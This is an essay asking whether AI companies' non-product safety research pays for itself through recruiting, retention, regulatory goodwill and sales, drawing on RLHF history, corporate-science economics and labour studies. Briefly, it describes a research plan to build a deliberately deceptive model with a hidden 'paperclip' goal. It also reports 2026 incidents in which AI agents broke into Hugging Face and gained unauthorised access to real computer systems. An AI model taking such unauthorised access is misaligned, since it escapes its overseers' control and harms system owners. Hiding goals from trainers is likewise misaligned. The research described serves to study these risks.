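# Does safety research that ships no product pay AI companies back through hiring, retention and trust?

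## The argument and the question it answers

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. A large branch, alignment, tries to make systems do what people actually want, including in situations their makers did not foresee. Universities and non-profits do some of this work. Much of the rest happens at the companies that build and sell the most capable models: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind; and Anthropic, which makes Claude and was founded in 2021 by seven former OpenAI employees.

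People disagree about why companies pay for AI safety research. The simplest answer is the commercial-demand explanation, which says the research grew mainly because its results help companies sell AI. A chatbot that ignores instructions, makes up facts or abuses customers is a bad product, and the people who know how to fix it are often safety researchers. Much of this explanation's appeal is that it doesn't require executives to be unusually virtuous.

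### The best case for commercial demand

Language models first learn to predict the next word of text from the internet, which is a different skill from answering a request. OpenAI's GPT-3 had up to 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but when researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, it produced more requests for short stories.

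OpenAI's remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked competing answers, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the language model produced answers, the reward model scored them, and training adjusted the language model to produce answers that scored higher.

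The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing needed to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending money on aligning existing models achieved more than spending it on training bigger ones. They also reported an "alignment tax", a loss of performance on some academic tests, and warned that a technique with a high tax might not be adopted.

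These figures come from the company selling the model, and they measure contractors' preferences rather than sales. The evidence on sales is thinner. Paul Christiano, who has the best claim to credit for any commercial benefit from RLHF, declined most of it. He worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 and later led the team that applied it to language models. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) wrote that RLHF did not yet matter much to the bottom line, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was close to the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of new investment. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's impact to its conversational format, its easy access and a public that had not noticed how good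 the models already were.

One comment under the post cited Sydney, the erratic chatbot that Microsoft put into its Bing search engine in early 2023, as an example of what a company gets without RLHF, but this relied on an outsider's guess about Sydney's training. Habryka and Christiano turned out to disagree less about money than it had seemed. Habryka was counting AI investment broadly, at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so his $10 billion was a rise of 2 to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that.

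The commercial-demand explanation depends more on who would have paid for RLHF in the first place. Habryka argued that no other capabilities-focused lab had built an RLHF pipeline between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, leaving aside Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. Christiano answered that his colleague John Schulman would have built it, or something equally good, anyway. Christiano may be right, but the people who began the work had a reason other than commercial demand, and they began well before there was a chatbot to sell.

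### Research with no product in view

Companies also pay for non-product safety research, which is safety work whose results they do not expect to put into a product within their planning period. Theoretical alignment, for example, consists of arguments and proofs about systems that mostly do not exist yet. Other researchers deliberately build misbehaving models to study them. Much of interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a model, also has no buyer.

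InstructGPT falls on the product side of that line without much argument. OpenAI's customers supplied prompts, and the company ran the models in production.

A project at Anthropic in the summer of 2023 is an example of safety research that ships no product. A reporter for Vox watched Evan Hubinger, a research scientist there, present a plan to build a version of Claude that lies. The model would have a public goal, such as giving helpful answers, and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Hubinger wanted to know whether RLHF would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, warned him not to assume the answer, because training might destroy naive deception simply for being inefficient. Either result would teach the team something about its safety methods, but neither would produce a feature or a model that customers want.

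RLHF itself began as safety research that shipped no product and later went into production. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robot tasks. People with no special expertise compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the agent learned from their choices, with feedback on less than 1% of what it did. Christiano wanted this to be a foundation for the harder problem of supervising systems whose actions people cannot easily judge. Most machine-learning researchers he talked to at the time thought human feedback was too expensive to be practical. A trial on language models in mid-2017 did not look good enough to scale up. A larger team finished a first language-model version in 2019 and polished it in a second paper, and some of its members started on production only after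 that. The InstructGPT paper came out in 2022, five years after the Atari work.

The label must therefore depend on what a company expected when it funded the work, not on how the work turned out. Otherwise every success would count as product research in hindsight, and the commercial-demand explanation would fit every case only because the cases had been relabelled. Interpretability may end up in products, as RLHF did. Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, argues that techniques for inspecting models already help engineers turn them into products. An executive might fund ten unpromising projects in the hope that one eventually leads to a product. That is a reasonable commercial motive, but it still depends on a product for its payoff. The indirect-payoff argument makes the bolder claim that a safety team can be worth what it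 costs the company even if none of its results ever ships.

### The indirect-payoff argument

An indirect payoff is money a company gains or saves by having a safety team, other than through product features. People usually make the argument for this payoff in one sentence, but the full argument needs six premises.

1. The company pays for safety research whose results it does not expect to put into a product.
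2. Four groups notice this research and care about it: researchers choosing an employer, staff deciding whether to stay, government officials, and businesses choosing a supplier.
3. They act on it. Researchers join, perhaps for less pay than a rival offers; staff stay longer; officials grant access, contracts or lighter rules; businesses buy.
4. They would act differently if the company closed the team and changed nothing else.
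5. The gains that would vanish with the team are larger than its cost.
6. The company's leaders fund the team because of those gains.

If all six hold, commercial demand accounts for the paperclip model as well as for InstructGPT.

The argument is plausible mainly because its second and third premises match common experience. People like to work for, and buy from, firms they respect. The fourth premise, about the team's marginal contribution, is much harder to establish. That contribution is the part of a benefit that would disappear if the team closed and everything else stayed the same. An engineer may join Anthropic for its founders, shares, models or general reputation for care, and might have joined just as readily if Hubinger's project had never existed. A survey in which staff praise the company's commitment to safety would not separate the project's effect from these other reasons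 for joining.

### A claim that defenders and critics share

According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told *Fortune* that the company's commercial success follows from its aim of building safe AI, because businesses want models they can easily control and understand. This claim is about the product, and it directly supports the commercial-demand explanation. It applies to research that ships no product only if buyers treat that research as a sign that the company is careful in its other work.

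Ellen cites nearly the same causes but reaches the opposite verdict. Ellen calls safety work at these companies harmful, partly because of "safety-washing", which means presenting work or commitments as safety when they do little to reduce risk. Ellen writes that looking serious about safety helps the companies recruit idealistic capability researchers, lobby politicians and market to consumers. Ellen also expects them to use their alignment work to avoid harder safety mandates. Recruiting capability researchers helps the business because they make models more powerful, whereas a safety team that attracted only more safety researchers would add to the wage bill without that benefit.

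80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and lists jobs at these companies, replied that such jobs can be the best step for some of its readers. It disputed Ellen's verdict but did not address the point about recruiting and lobbying. Another commenter did, arguing that if a worried researcher turns the job down, the company will hire someone less worried and the safety-washing will continue slightly less well. That may be right about one researcher, but we can't infer from it what would happen if the whole team left.

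Amodei, a chief executive, and Ellen, a hostile critic, agree about cause and effect, but that does not settle the matter, because neither offered measurements and both have a use for the claim. Amodei was talking to the business press while his company was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Ellen uses the claim as a reason to tell researchers to stay away.

The argument is also much older than the companies. In *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), the economist Milton Friedman famously argued that business has one social responsibility, to increase its profits within the rules of the game. He reasoned that an executive works for the owners, so an executive who spends their money on social causes is in effect taxing them without a vote. He also discussed spending that only looks like charity. A company that employs much of a small town may benefit from paying for local amenities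 or better local government, since this can attract desirable employees, cut the wage bill and reduce theft and sabotage. Friedman accepted such spending but disliked the practice of justifying it as social responsibility, which he called "hypocritical window dressing". He admitted that he could not summon much indignation about it, but he admired owners who disdained such talk as approaching fraud.

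Friedman's reasoning about the town's amenities also applies to an alignment team, which could help a company recruit and let it pay lower wages. But if a safety team pays for itself, then by Friedman's accounting the owners have given nothing up, which is awkward for companies that claim credit for their safety teams. Friedman also held that an executive who lowers wages for a social purpose is spending the employees' money, unless they would have spent it that way themselves. On this view, researchers who knowingly accept less pay to work at a company with a serious safety team would be paying for part of the team themselves.

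Friedman also allowed that owners may want something other than money, as the founders of a hospital or a school do, and that the manager's duty is then to that purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 to offer shares to the public, describes a public benefit corporation. The company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters, and a trust with no financial stake will elect most of the board. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told Vox in 2023 that investors who cared only about returns might do better to invest elsewhere. If the people in control want safety research for its own sake, the teams can exist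 without bringing the company a financial return.

However, a company's legal form is weak evidence of what its people want. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic claims a big mission while trying to sound as normal as possible, and that it plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That may mean the company's priorities have changed, or only that lawyers write such filings for investors, who have little reason to reward talk of sacrifice.

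Whether the payoff exists is therefore a separate question from whether it explains why companies fund the teams. The first five premises concern the payoff, and pay offers, resignations, government decisions and contracts can all provide evidence about them. The sixth concerns motive. Founders who wanted the research anyway may find that it also attracts engineers, in which case the payoff is real but explains little. An executive may also fund a team because they firmly believe it wins talent and trust, and be wrong. The belief then explains the team even though there is no payoff. RLHF had a benefit quite different from the motive behind it. Christiano took it up to prepare for problems that customers did not yet have, and it made OpenAI's models more useful to paying customers.

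## What a team that ships nothing must earn to pay for itself

A safety team pays for itself if it earns or saves the company more each year than it costs. When none of its results reach a product, the money has to come from the people in the indirect-payoff argument: recruits, existing staff, government officials and business customers. The condition is:

> cost of the team < pay saved + (departures avoided × cost of replacing one person) + (fall in the probability of a regulatory loss × size of the loss) + (extra sales × margin)

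Pay saved is the total pay that workers give up because they like something else about the job. Economists call the amount each worker gives up a compensating differential. Replacing someone means paying for the search, the signing bonus and the months before the new hire is useful. A regulatory loss might be a fine, a cancelled government contract or a model the company has to hold back. The margin is what remains of an extra dollar of sales after the cost of serving the customer.

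Each term should include only what the team adds. If researchers accept 10% less pay to work at a company, and would still accept 8% less if the team closed, the team saves the company 2%. The lower pay that the safety researchers themselves accept doesn't belong on the right-hand side, because it already reduces the team's cost.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A company spends $300 million a year on a safety team that ships nothing, and gets these benefits from it:

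| Benefit | Assumption | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| Pay saved | 1,000 other researchers on $1.5m each accept 5% less | $75m |
| Departures avoided | 30 fewer departures, at $3m each | $90m |
| Regulatory loss | A $5bn loss becomes one percentage point less likely | $50m |
| Extra sales | Sales of $20bn rise 0.5%, at a 40% margin | $40m |
| Total | | $255m |

The team loses the company $45 million a year. If the researchers accept 10% less pay instead of 5%, the savings on pay double to $150 million, the total rises to $330 million, and the team makes a profit of $30 million. The team breaks even at a pay discount of 8%.

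Economists have found scientists who accept lower pay for work they value, but judging whether a safety team pays for itself requires measuring that discount to within a few percentage points. Suppose pay among similar researchers has a standard deviation of 30%, and an economist compares two companies, one with a safety team and one without. To distinguish a 5% discount from an 8% one, the economist would need an estimate accurate to within about three points, and so roughly 800 researchers at each company. Mowshowitz, writing at thezvi, reads Anthropic's share filing as showing about 5,300 employees in all roles in September 2026. Even with 800 researchers at each company, the companies would also differ in their founders, shares and models, which is a bigger problem than sample size.

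The other terms are no easier to estimate. The $45 million loss would also disappear if the team prevented 45 departures rather than 30, or if sales rose by 1.1% rather than 0.5%. It would also disappear if the regulatory loss became 1.9 percentage points less likely rather than one, but nobody can observe a change that small in the probability of an event that may happen once or never. The terms also overlap. A researcher who is fond of the company may accept a lower salary or turn down a rival's offer, but if the company uses that fondness to cut pay by 10%, some of the 30 people it expected to keep will leave.

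Whether such a team pays for itself depends heavily on the company's size. In 2023, when Hubinger was planning his paperclip model, Anthropic's revenue was $41 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). A 0.5% rise in sales at a 40% margin would have earned it $82,000. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, its revenue was $16.8 billion. Over a year at that pace, the same rise and margin would earn about $134 million, enough to turn the example's loss into a gain with the same team. So customers' trust can't have covered the cost of such research in 2023, although executives may have been building a reputation for later.

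The 40% margin is a guess too. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the first half of 2026 was 10%, and at that rate the extra sales in the example would be worth $10 million. That figure is probably too low, because an operating margin also deducts research costs, which don't rise when one more customer signs up.

The inequality leaves out some things, including investors. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the laboratories' calls for caution seemed meant to win investors over before the laboratories sold shares (Hindustan Times, *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, 2026). Anthropic had raised about $141 billion by June 2026. If a reputation for safety improved its terms by half a percent, it gained roughly $700 million, more than twice the yearly cost of the team in the example.

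A safety team can also reduce goodwill toward its employer. Wang and Soni, reporting for Reuters on Anthropic's prospectus, noted that Hubinger had put the chance of AI killing humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". A company that hires people because they worry about AI should expect some of them to voice those worries publicly. Such statements may frighten customers or persuade them that the company employs honest people.

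### What is known about real costs

Anthropic's prospectus gives no figure for spending on safety research. Wang and Soni report that the company called the work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear, and said it must divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff. It also said it believes "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI. Companies have legal reasons to promise investors little, so the admission is only weak evidence that the payoff is small. It more strongly suggests that Anthropic was unwilling to claim, in a document it can be sued over, that the research pays for itself.

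The closest thing to a cost figure is the share of computing power, or "compute", that goes to safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how much of the company's research AI systems do, how well people oversee those systems and how the company allocates compute. About 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). The share was 12% for research that AI itself carried out. The week ran from 13 to 20 July, according to *אנתרופיק מציגה* in the Israeli business newspaper Globes.

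The share of compute that goes to safety depends heavily on what counts as safety. Soni reports that Anthropic called its figures conservative because it counted compute as capability work when that compute served safety and capability equally. Early work on RLHF might therefore have been put in either category. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (2026) made the category vaguer by describing the same 6 to 12% as going to "safety monitoring", which sounds like watching models in use rather than studying them. The article also gave the figure as a share of the company's computing resources rather than of its research compute.

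Anthropic's rule resembles one that Westover and Sheffield later proposed for outside regulation in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (2026). They preferred to count doubtful work as capability, so that companies couldn't escape the definition by relabelling their projects. They also treated activities that use little compute as negligible. That makes sense for slowing AI development, which requires limiting compute, but it would badly distort a safety team's accounts. A theorist who writes proofs may earn as much as an engineer who trains models and use almost no compute.

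Applying the 6% to the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 gives about $540 million. This is a very loose upper limit on six months of safety compute, because the $8.9 billion also covers the compute that answers customers' questions, while the 6% applies only to research and comes from a single week. The estimate leaves out salaries and includes safety research that Anthropic expects to use in products. The invented $300 million is not absurd, but it could be several times too high or too low.

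Comparable figures from other companies are scarce. In 2023, OpenAI promised a long-term safety team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, but that figure doesn't show how much the team actually used. Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute and let independent auditors check the numbers. Their sample disclosure uses illustrative figures of 64% for capability research and 4% for other research.

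Using compute for safety research also has an opportunity cost. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, so extra compute for safety has to come out of one of the other two. The company loses sales now if it takes the compute from customers, and delays its next model if it takes it from capability research. Anthropic told investors that new models drive its customers' usage, and therefore its revenue, so a delay could cost it far more than the price of the chips.

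### A team can pay for itself and still be too big

Suppose the example's better case holds and a $300 million team brings in $330 million. A company that wanted only profit might still shrink the team. Say the first $100 million of spending brings in $200 million, because it pays for well-known researchers and a steady supply of papers. The second $100 million brings in $90 million, and the third brings in $40 million. (These numbers are invented too.) The whole team makes a $30 million profit, but a team a third of its size would make $100 million.

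This is the difference between average and marginal benefit. The average dollar in the example returns $1.10, while the last dollar returns about 40 cents. Reputation probably behaves somewhat like this. A bank's purchasing department may not notice alignment papers at all, and if it does, the hundredth of the year is unlikely to impress it as much as the first.

Evidence that a company gains from having a safety team would not explain the team's size. Commercial demand might explain 50 of the researchers, and the founders' convictions another 100. Or the founders might have paid for 50 anyway, and the marketing department might want more. Distinguishing these cases would require seeing what happens when a team grows or shrinks by a known amount, which a single figure such as Anthropic's 6% can't show.

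### When the founders already have the reputation

Some of the benefit may come from sources other than the research team. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic lists Dario Amodei's reputation among the risks to its business. If damage to his reputation could hurt the company, his reputation presumably helps it now. The technology analyst Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, attributed the commercial advantage to Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety, which he thinks gives the company licence to favour its business aggressively and even to challenge the American government.

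If customers trust Anthropic because they trust Amodei, closing an interpretability team might not affect that trust. But the founders' reputation may depend on continuing such research. Amodei can talk credibly about the dangers of AI partly because he employs people who study them, and a journalist would surely ask him why he had closed the team.

Opening a safety team and closing one therefore test different things. Closing a team makes news, while nobody is disappointed by a company that never had one, so the loss after a closure may be larger than the gain the team brought when it was new. The inequality should count this loss, but part of it comes from the announcement, and a company could avoid much of it by letting the team shrink quietly as people leave.

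### Why visible work should win

If safety research pays off only through reputation, it earns money only when people outside the company know about it. Customers and officials can respond to papers, demonstrations and press coverage, but a company that cares only about profit won't fund research they never hear about. If the indirect-payoff argument is right, such a company would favor striking results and underfund slow or secret work. Its teams would also have little reason to check whether their own earlier findings hold up.

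Visible research can still be good research. Hubinger's paperclip project addressed a serious question with a reporter in the room. A profit-seeking company and a worried founder might both have approved it, so the project is poor evidence of whether profit or worry motivated the funding.

Recruits are harder to fool than customers because a researcher with a job offer can ask what the team is working on, talk to people who have left and read the team's code after joining. If safety research benefits the company mainly by helping it hire safety researchers, the company has some reason to fund work that experts respect, even when the public never hears of it. That incentive is weaker when the recruits are capability researchers, who may want only to feel that someone else at the company is taking care of safety.

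The little evidence on whether companies neglect less visible work is inconclusive. In May 2026, according to a safety roadmap, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase of its "moonshot R&D" projects from 15 May to 30 September. It wanted to use the resources for a broader goal, where it expected to make progress sooner and judged the safety benefits to be greater. It had also grown sceptical that it could achieve one of its long-range ideas, isolated computer networks, within a year or two. The delay could reflect neglect of long-term work or a sensible response to more urgent problems. Isolated networks are also a security measure, so the case is weak evidence about how companies treat alignment theory.

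Amodei's account of his company's sacrifices is more awkward for the indirect-payoff argument. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a reply in which he listed sacrifices that showed Anthropic's commitment. They included policy stands, filtering and delays, but no long-horizon research. If such research earned the company trust, one would expect its chief executive to mention it when somebody questioned whether he could be trusted. Perhaps he left it out because research is a poor way to prove commitment, since a rival can publish papers too, while delaying a product visibly costs money.

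Outside inspection could change which safety research benefits a company. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) proposes that companies devote a minimum share of their compute to safety and publish nearly all the resulting code and findings. Publication is meant to spare auditors from judging what counts as safety research, since a company would be reluctant to publish work that helps its rivals build better models. It would also make dull but useful research visible, which could earn the company some credit. Anthropic has also said that it will let independent evaluators work inside the company with access to its internal systems. They would be well placed to see whether its unpublished safety research is thriving or exists in name only.

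### The precedent of corporate science

Companies paid for research with no product in view long before AI safety. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg asked why in *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* (1990). The puzzle was that basic research rarely aims at a particular use and competitors can read the results without paying for them.

Part of Rosenberg's answer was that companies often make basic scientific discoveries while trying to fix something else. Bell Laboratories asked Karl Jansky to find the source of the static on its transatlantic radio telephone service, and he discovered radio waves coming from the Milky Way. Rosenberg also argued that a company can't make much use of other people's science unless it employs scientists who can understand and judge it. He called basic research a "ticket of admission" to a network of information. A company that makes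 a discovery first may also have some years' head start, even if others eventually learn of it.

All of this applies fairly well to AI safety. An alignment team can read papers from universities and rival laboratories and tell its colleagues which ones matter. But the benefits Rosenberg describes reach the company mostly through better products, so they lend little support to the argument that safety research pays off through hiring, retention and trust.

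The later history is less encouraging. In *The decline of science in corporate R&D* (2018), Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi studied listed American companies between 1980 and 2006 and found that company scientists published less over the period in a range of industries. They also compared companies' market values with their publications and patents, and found that investors valued scientific research less over time, while the value of patents held steady. Patents continued to draw on science, so it was still useful to inventors, but large companies had become less willing to produce it themselves.

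Corporate laboratories had prestige and attracted gifted people who wanted to publish. If such benefits could sustain research on their own, they should have slowed this decline, but evidently they weren't enough. The comparison with AI companies is imperfect. A drug company can leave basic biology to universities and buy a promising start-up later, whereas much safety research needs access to the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies have. The data also end in 2006, before Google and Facebook built large AI laboratories whose scientists published freely. An AI company may value its scientists' goodwill far more than a chemical company did in 1995, because few people can do the work and rivals offer them so much money.

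### Does commerce fix the amount of safety work?

In a simple equilibrium model from September 2026, a company buys safety work until the next dollar spent would prevent less than a dollar of losses. A charity then pays outsiders to do the same sort of work and publishes the results. This makes the company's models safer at no cost to the company, so its own next dollar prevents less than before, and it cuts back. If the outside work is a perfect substitute, the company cuts exactly as much as the charity added, and total spending doesn't change. If the company cuts 60 cents for every outside dollar, total spending rises by 40 cents.

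The model has a second feedback loop, driven by public alarm. When AI systems do something visibly dangerous, companies and governments worry more and put more effort into safety. That effort makes further incidents rarer, and the worry fades. Charitable work that prevents small incidents may therefore achieve less than it seems to, because it also prevents the alarm that would have made companies act. On this view, outsiders do better to fund work that companies wouldn't do on their own, such as ambitious approaches to alignment or campaigns for regulation.

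The substitution claim has some merit, and Christiano said much the same about his own part in RLHF. Habryka objected that a company may have a commercial reason to do something and still fail to see it for years, and his objection applies here too. The model works best when executives know what each kind of safety work is worth to them, and Anthropic's remarks to its investors suggest that they don't.

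The claim about alarm fits the events of 2026 better. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. By late September, after further incidents, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and a fourth that the UK AI Security Institute had reported, and sets out changes to the company's safety and security work. But founders who cared about safety for its own sake would have reacted to the same incidents in much the same way. The responses show that safety effort rises with alarm, but not whether the companies acted out of conscience or concern about lost profits.

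Anthropic's 6% could eventually provide a better test, because the company has said it will publish such figures regularly. The sample week ended on 20 July, ten days before Anthropic reported its own three incidents, so if alarm leads companies to do more safety work, later shares should be higher. But the share going to safety also rises if a company pauses some of its capability training and does no more safety research than before, so outsiders would need to know the amounts of compute as well as the percentages.

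Gan's model includes the public benefit of safety research, which the commercial model leaves out. In it, a regulator divides compute to reduce the risk of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose and how long new capabilities take to arrive. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, taking extra safety compute from customers early on reduces it to 51%; if it is 25%, it falls to 14%. These figures depend on Gan's assumptions about how well safety research works. But almost all of the benefit goes to people who never paid the company, and none of it would appear in the inequality, so a team could be worth far more to the public than it costs and still lose money for its employer.

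The equilibrium model also covers less safety research than it first appears to. In the model, companies have a commercial incentive to prevent incidents that would embarrass them, anger their customers or bring in regulators, and the work that prevents such incidents is close to ordinary product safety. Under the model, the commercial incentive for research on catastrophic risk was quite low until the summer of 2026, though some companies may fund such research for other reasons. Anthropic was planning an AI model obsessed with paperclips in 2023, when it had little revenue to protect and no incident of this kind to recover from. The equilibrium model offers no commercial reason for that project unless it was already winning over recruits, staff or officials.

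## Recruiting safety-motivated researchers

A candidate who cares about AI safety can save a company money by accepting less pay, accepting an offer quickly, or applying when they would otherwise have stayed at a university. The payoff depends heavily on which job they take. Lower pay on the safety team only makes that team cheaper. For the indirect payoff to be large, the team must attract engineers and capability researchers to the company who will never do safety research themselves.

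### Why a worker might accept less

Night shifts pay extra because most people dislike them, and pleasant jobs can pay less. Economists call these pay differences compensating differentials. Suppose a researcher has offers to do the same work at two companies, and working at the one with a serious safety team is worth $100,000 a year to her. That company can offer her nearly $100,000 less than its rival and still hire her.

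A company can save that much on everyone only if it needs few enough people. Say 200 researchers feel as she does and the rest don't care. A company that needs 150 researchers can hire them from the first group and pay each of them $100,000 less. A company that needs 1,000 must also hire 800 people who don't care, at the full market rate. If it pays people in the same job alike, the 200 get the full rate too. Anthropic now employs thousands of people, so any discount it had as a small start-up has probably shrunk.

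Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, model employees who care about their employer's mission. A worker chooses an effort level, *e*, which is also the probability that the project succeeds. Success earns the worker a bonus, *b*, and a worker who believes in the mission also gets satisfaction worth *θ* in money. The burden of effort, also measured in money, is *e*²/2, so this worker's best choice is *e* = *b* + *θ*. A dollar's worth of satisfaction therefore raises effort as much as a dollar of bonus.

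If the worker has poor alternatives, the employer can pay a small bonus, or none, and rely on the satisfaction. AI researchers have excellent alternatives, so their employer has to match an outside offer worth *u*. With the fixed wage set to zero for simplicity, the bonus is then:

> b = √(2u) − θ

Suppose a researcher's outside offer is worth $320,000 after subtracting the cost of effort. A researcher who doesn't care about the mission needs a bonus of $800,000 for success, while one who gets $200,000 worth of satisfaction from success needs only $600,000. Both succeed 80% of the time, so the company pays an average of $640,000 to the first and $480,000 to the second, which is a quarter less. The two work equally hard, so when outside offers are this good, the company's whole gain comes from lower pay.

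Besley and Ghatak also considered an employer who can choose the mission. In their example, where the worker has poor alternatives and a contract can fix the mission in advance, the employer does best by choosing a mission halfway between its own ideal and the worker's. The compromise makes the worker more motivated, so the bonus can be smaller. An alignment team might be such a compromise, in which an executive who would rather spend everything on bigger models gives up some computing power to please the people who build the models.

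No contract can specify what an alignment team will be studying in three years. Researchers who expect the company to abandon its mission have no reason to accept lower pay for the sake of that mission. Besley and Ghatak suggest that a board of trustees can guard against such a change, and the trust that will elect most of Anthropic's board might reassure recruits in the same way. But it would reassure them only about the mission in general, since trustees could close any particular team and still uphold the mission.

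Kjell Arne Brekke and Karine Nyborg's *Attracting responsible employees* (2008) addresses a different problem, which is that employers often can't see how conscientiously someone works, especially in a team. In their model, people with a strong conscience shirk less and also prefer a responsible employer. A responsible company can therefore pay less than its rivals, and the lower pay deters people who only want money. Good conduct costs the company something, but it gets staff who work properly without supervision. Such staff would be valuable in AI research, where a careless test can make a dangerous model look safe.

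According to SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), Anthropic gives every candidate a culture interview and is comfortable rejecting even excellent people who don't share its mission. But candidates can rehearse an answer about humanity's future much more easily than they can fake a willingness to earn half as much. When a job pays millions, the salary no longer deters people who only want money, so the company has to rely on its interviewers.

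### Scientists with more than one offer

It is hard to measure how much pay people give up for work they value, because the best workers tend to get both higher pay and better working conditions. Suppose a brilliant biologist can choose between $200,000 at a company that lets her publish and $220,000 at one that doesn't. An average biologist has the same choice at $120,000 and $130,000. If she takes the job with publishing and he takes the one without, an economist who compares only their salaries will conclude that freedom to publish raises pay by $70,000. In fact, the job with publishing pays her $20,000 less than her alternative, and it would have paid him $10,000 less.

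Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, solved this problem by comparing the job offers that each postdoctoral biologist had received. A given biologist's more scientific offers paid less. This was still true when he left out academic jobs, so low university pay does not explain the result. But the result depended critically on comparing offers made to the same person, which a comparison of average pay at two AI companies would not do.

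The biologists accepted lower pay to do science in their own jobs. Stern's result is therefore good evidence that alignment researchers might work for less than they could earn elsewhere, but much weaker evidence that an engineer would accept less because other people at the company study alignment.

Some people who seem to want to do safety research may also have a strong desire to publish. *The Price of Silence*, by Sauermann and Roach, examines how much extra pay scientists require to give up publishing. Those who wanted to advance knowledge required more than those who published mainly to improve their job prospects, and more able and better-trained scientists also required more. If an AI company keeps its capability research secret but publishes its safety research, its safety team may be one of the few places in the company where such people can publish. The company could then attract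 them by letting them publish about almost anything.

OpenAI's founders saw openness as a way to recruit. In January 2016, a few weeks after they announced the organisation, its research director, Ilya Sutskever, emailed Elon Musk and others about how much of its work to share. He thought it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term because it would help with recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024, after Musk sued it.

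OpenAI selected these emails for release because they helped its case against Musk. Even so, they are better evidence of motive than an executive's statements to journalists, because Sutskever was writing privately to the colleagues who had to make the decision. They show that the leaders of an AI company once valued a research policy partly for its effect on hiring. However, the policy was openness rather than safety, and Sutskever expected it to stop being useful. A famous laboratory with valuable shares has less need than a new one to offer talented people other reasons to join.

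### Experiments with real jobs

Two sets of experiments come closer to the engineer's situation. In these, researchers hired people for routine tasks and varied what they told them about the employer's good works. The match is imperfect because some of the messages tied the good works to the job itself. For *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. She offered a one-minute job interpreting images and asked each worker which payments between nothing and 30 cents they would accept. She drew a payment at random and gave the job to everyone who had agreed to that amount. Workers had no reason to exaggerate, since asking for more could lose them the job but couldn't raise the payment.

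Before naming their price, some of the workers read about the company's donations to charity. In two of the four versions of this message, the company promised to give ten cents to a charity when the worker finished the job, but the workers' prices didn't differ reliably between versions. Among the 434 workers in the final sample, those who had read the message wanted 14.0 cents on average, and the others wanted 15.8. This difference of 11 or 12% was only marginally significant, so it could fairly easily be chance. The effect was much clearer among workers with perfect records. Without the message, they wanted about seven cents more than other workers, and the message cut that gap by about six cents.

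Burbano then worked with a real start-up that was hiring for data entry on Elance, a site for larger freelance jobs. Of the 79 applicants, those who had read that the company wanted to have a positive effect on the community and the environment bid $73 on average, while the rest bid $131. This 44% reduction is the study's best-known result, but a few very high bids inflated it. When Burbano removed the extreme bids and adjusted for the applicants' characteristics, the difference fell to around $30. The message also promised excellent customer service, and she couldn't separate the effect of that promise from the effect of the company's social and environmental aims.

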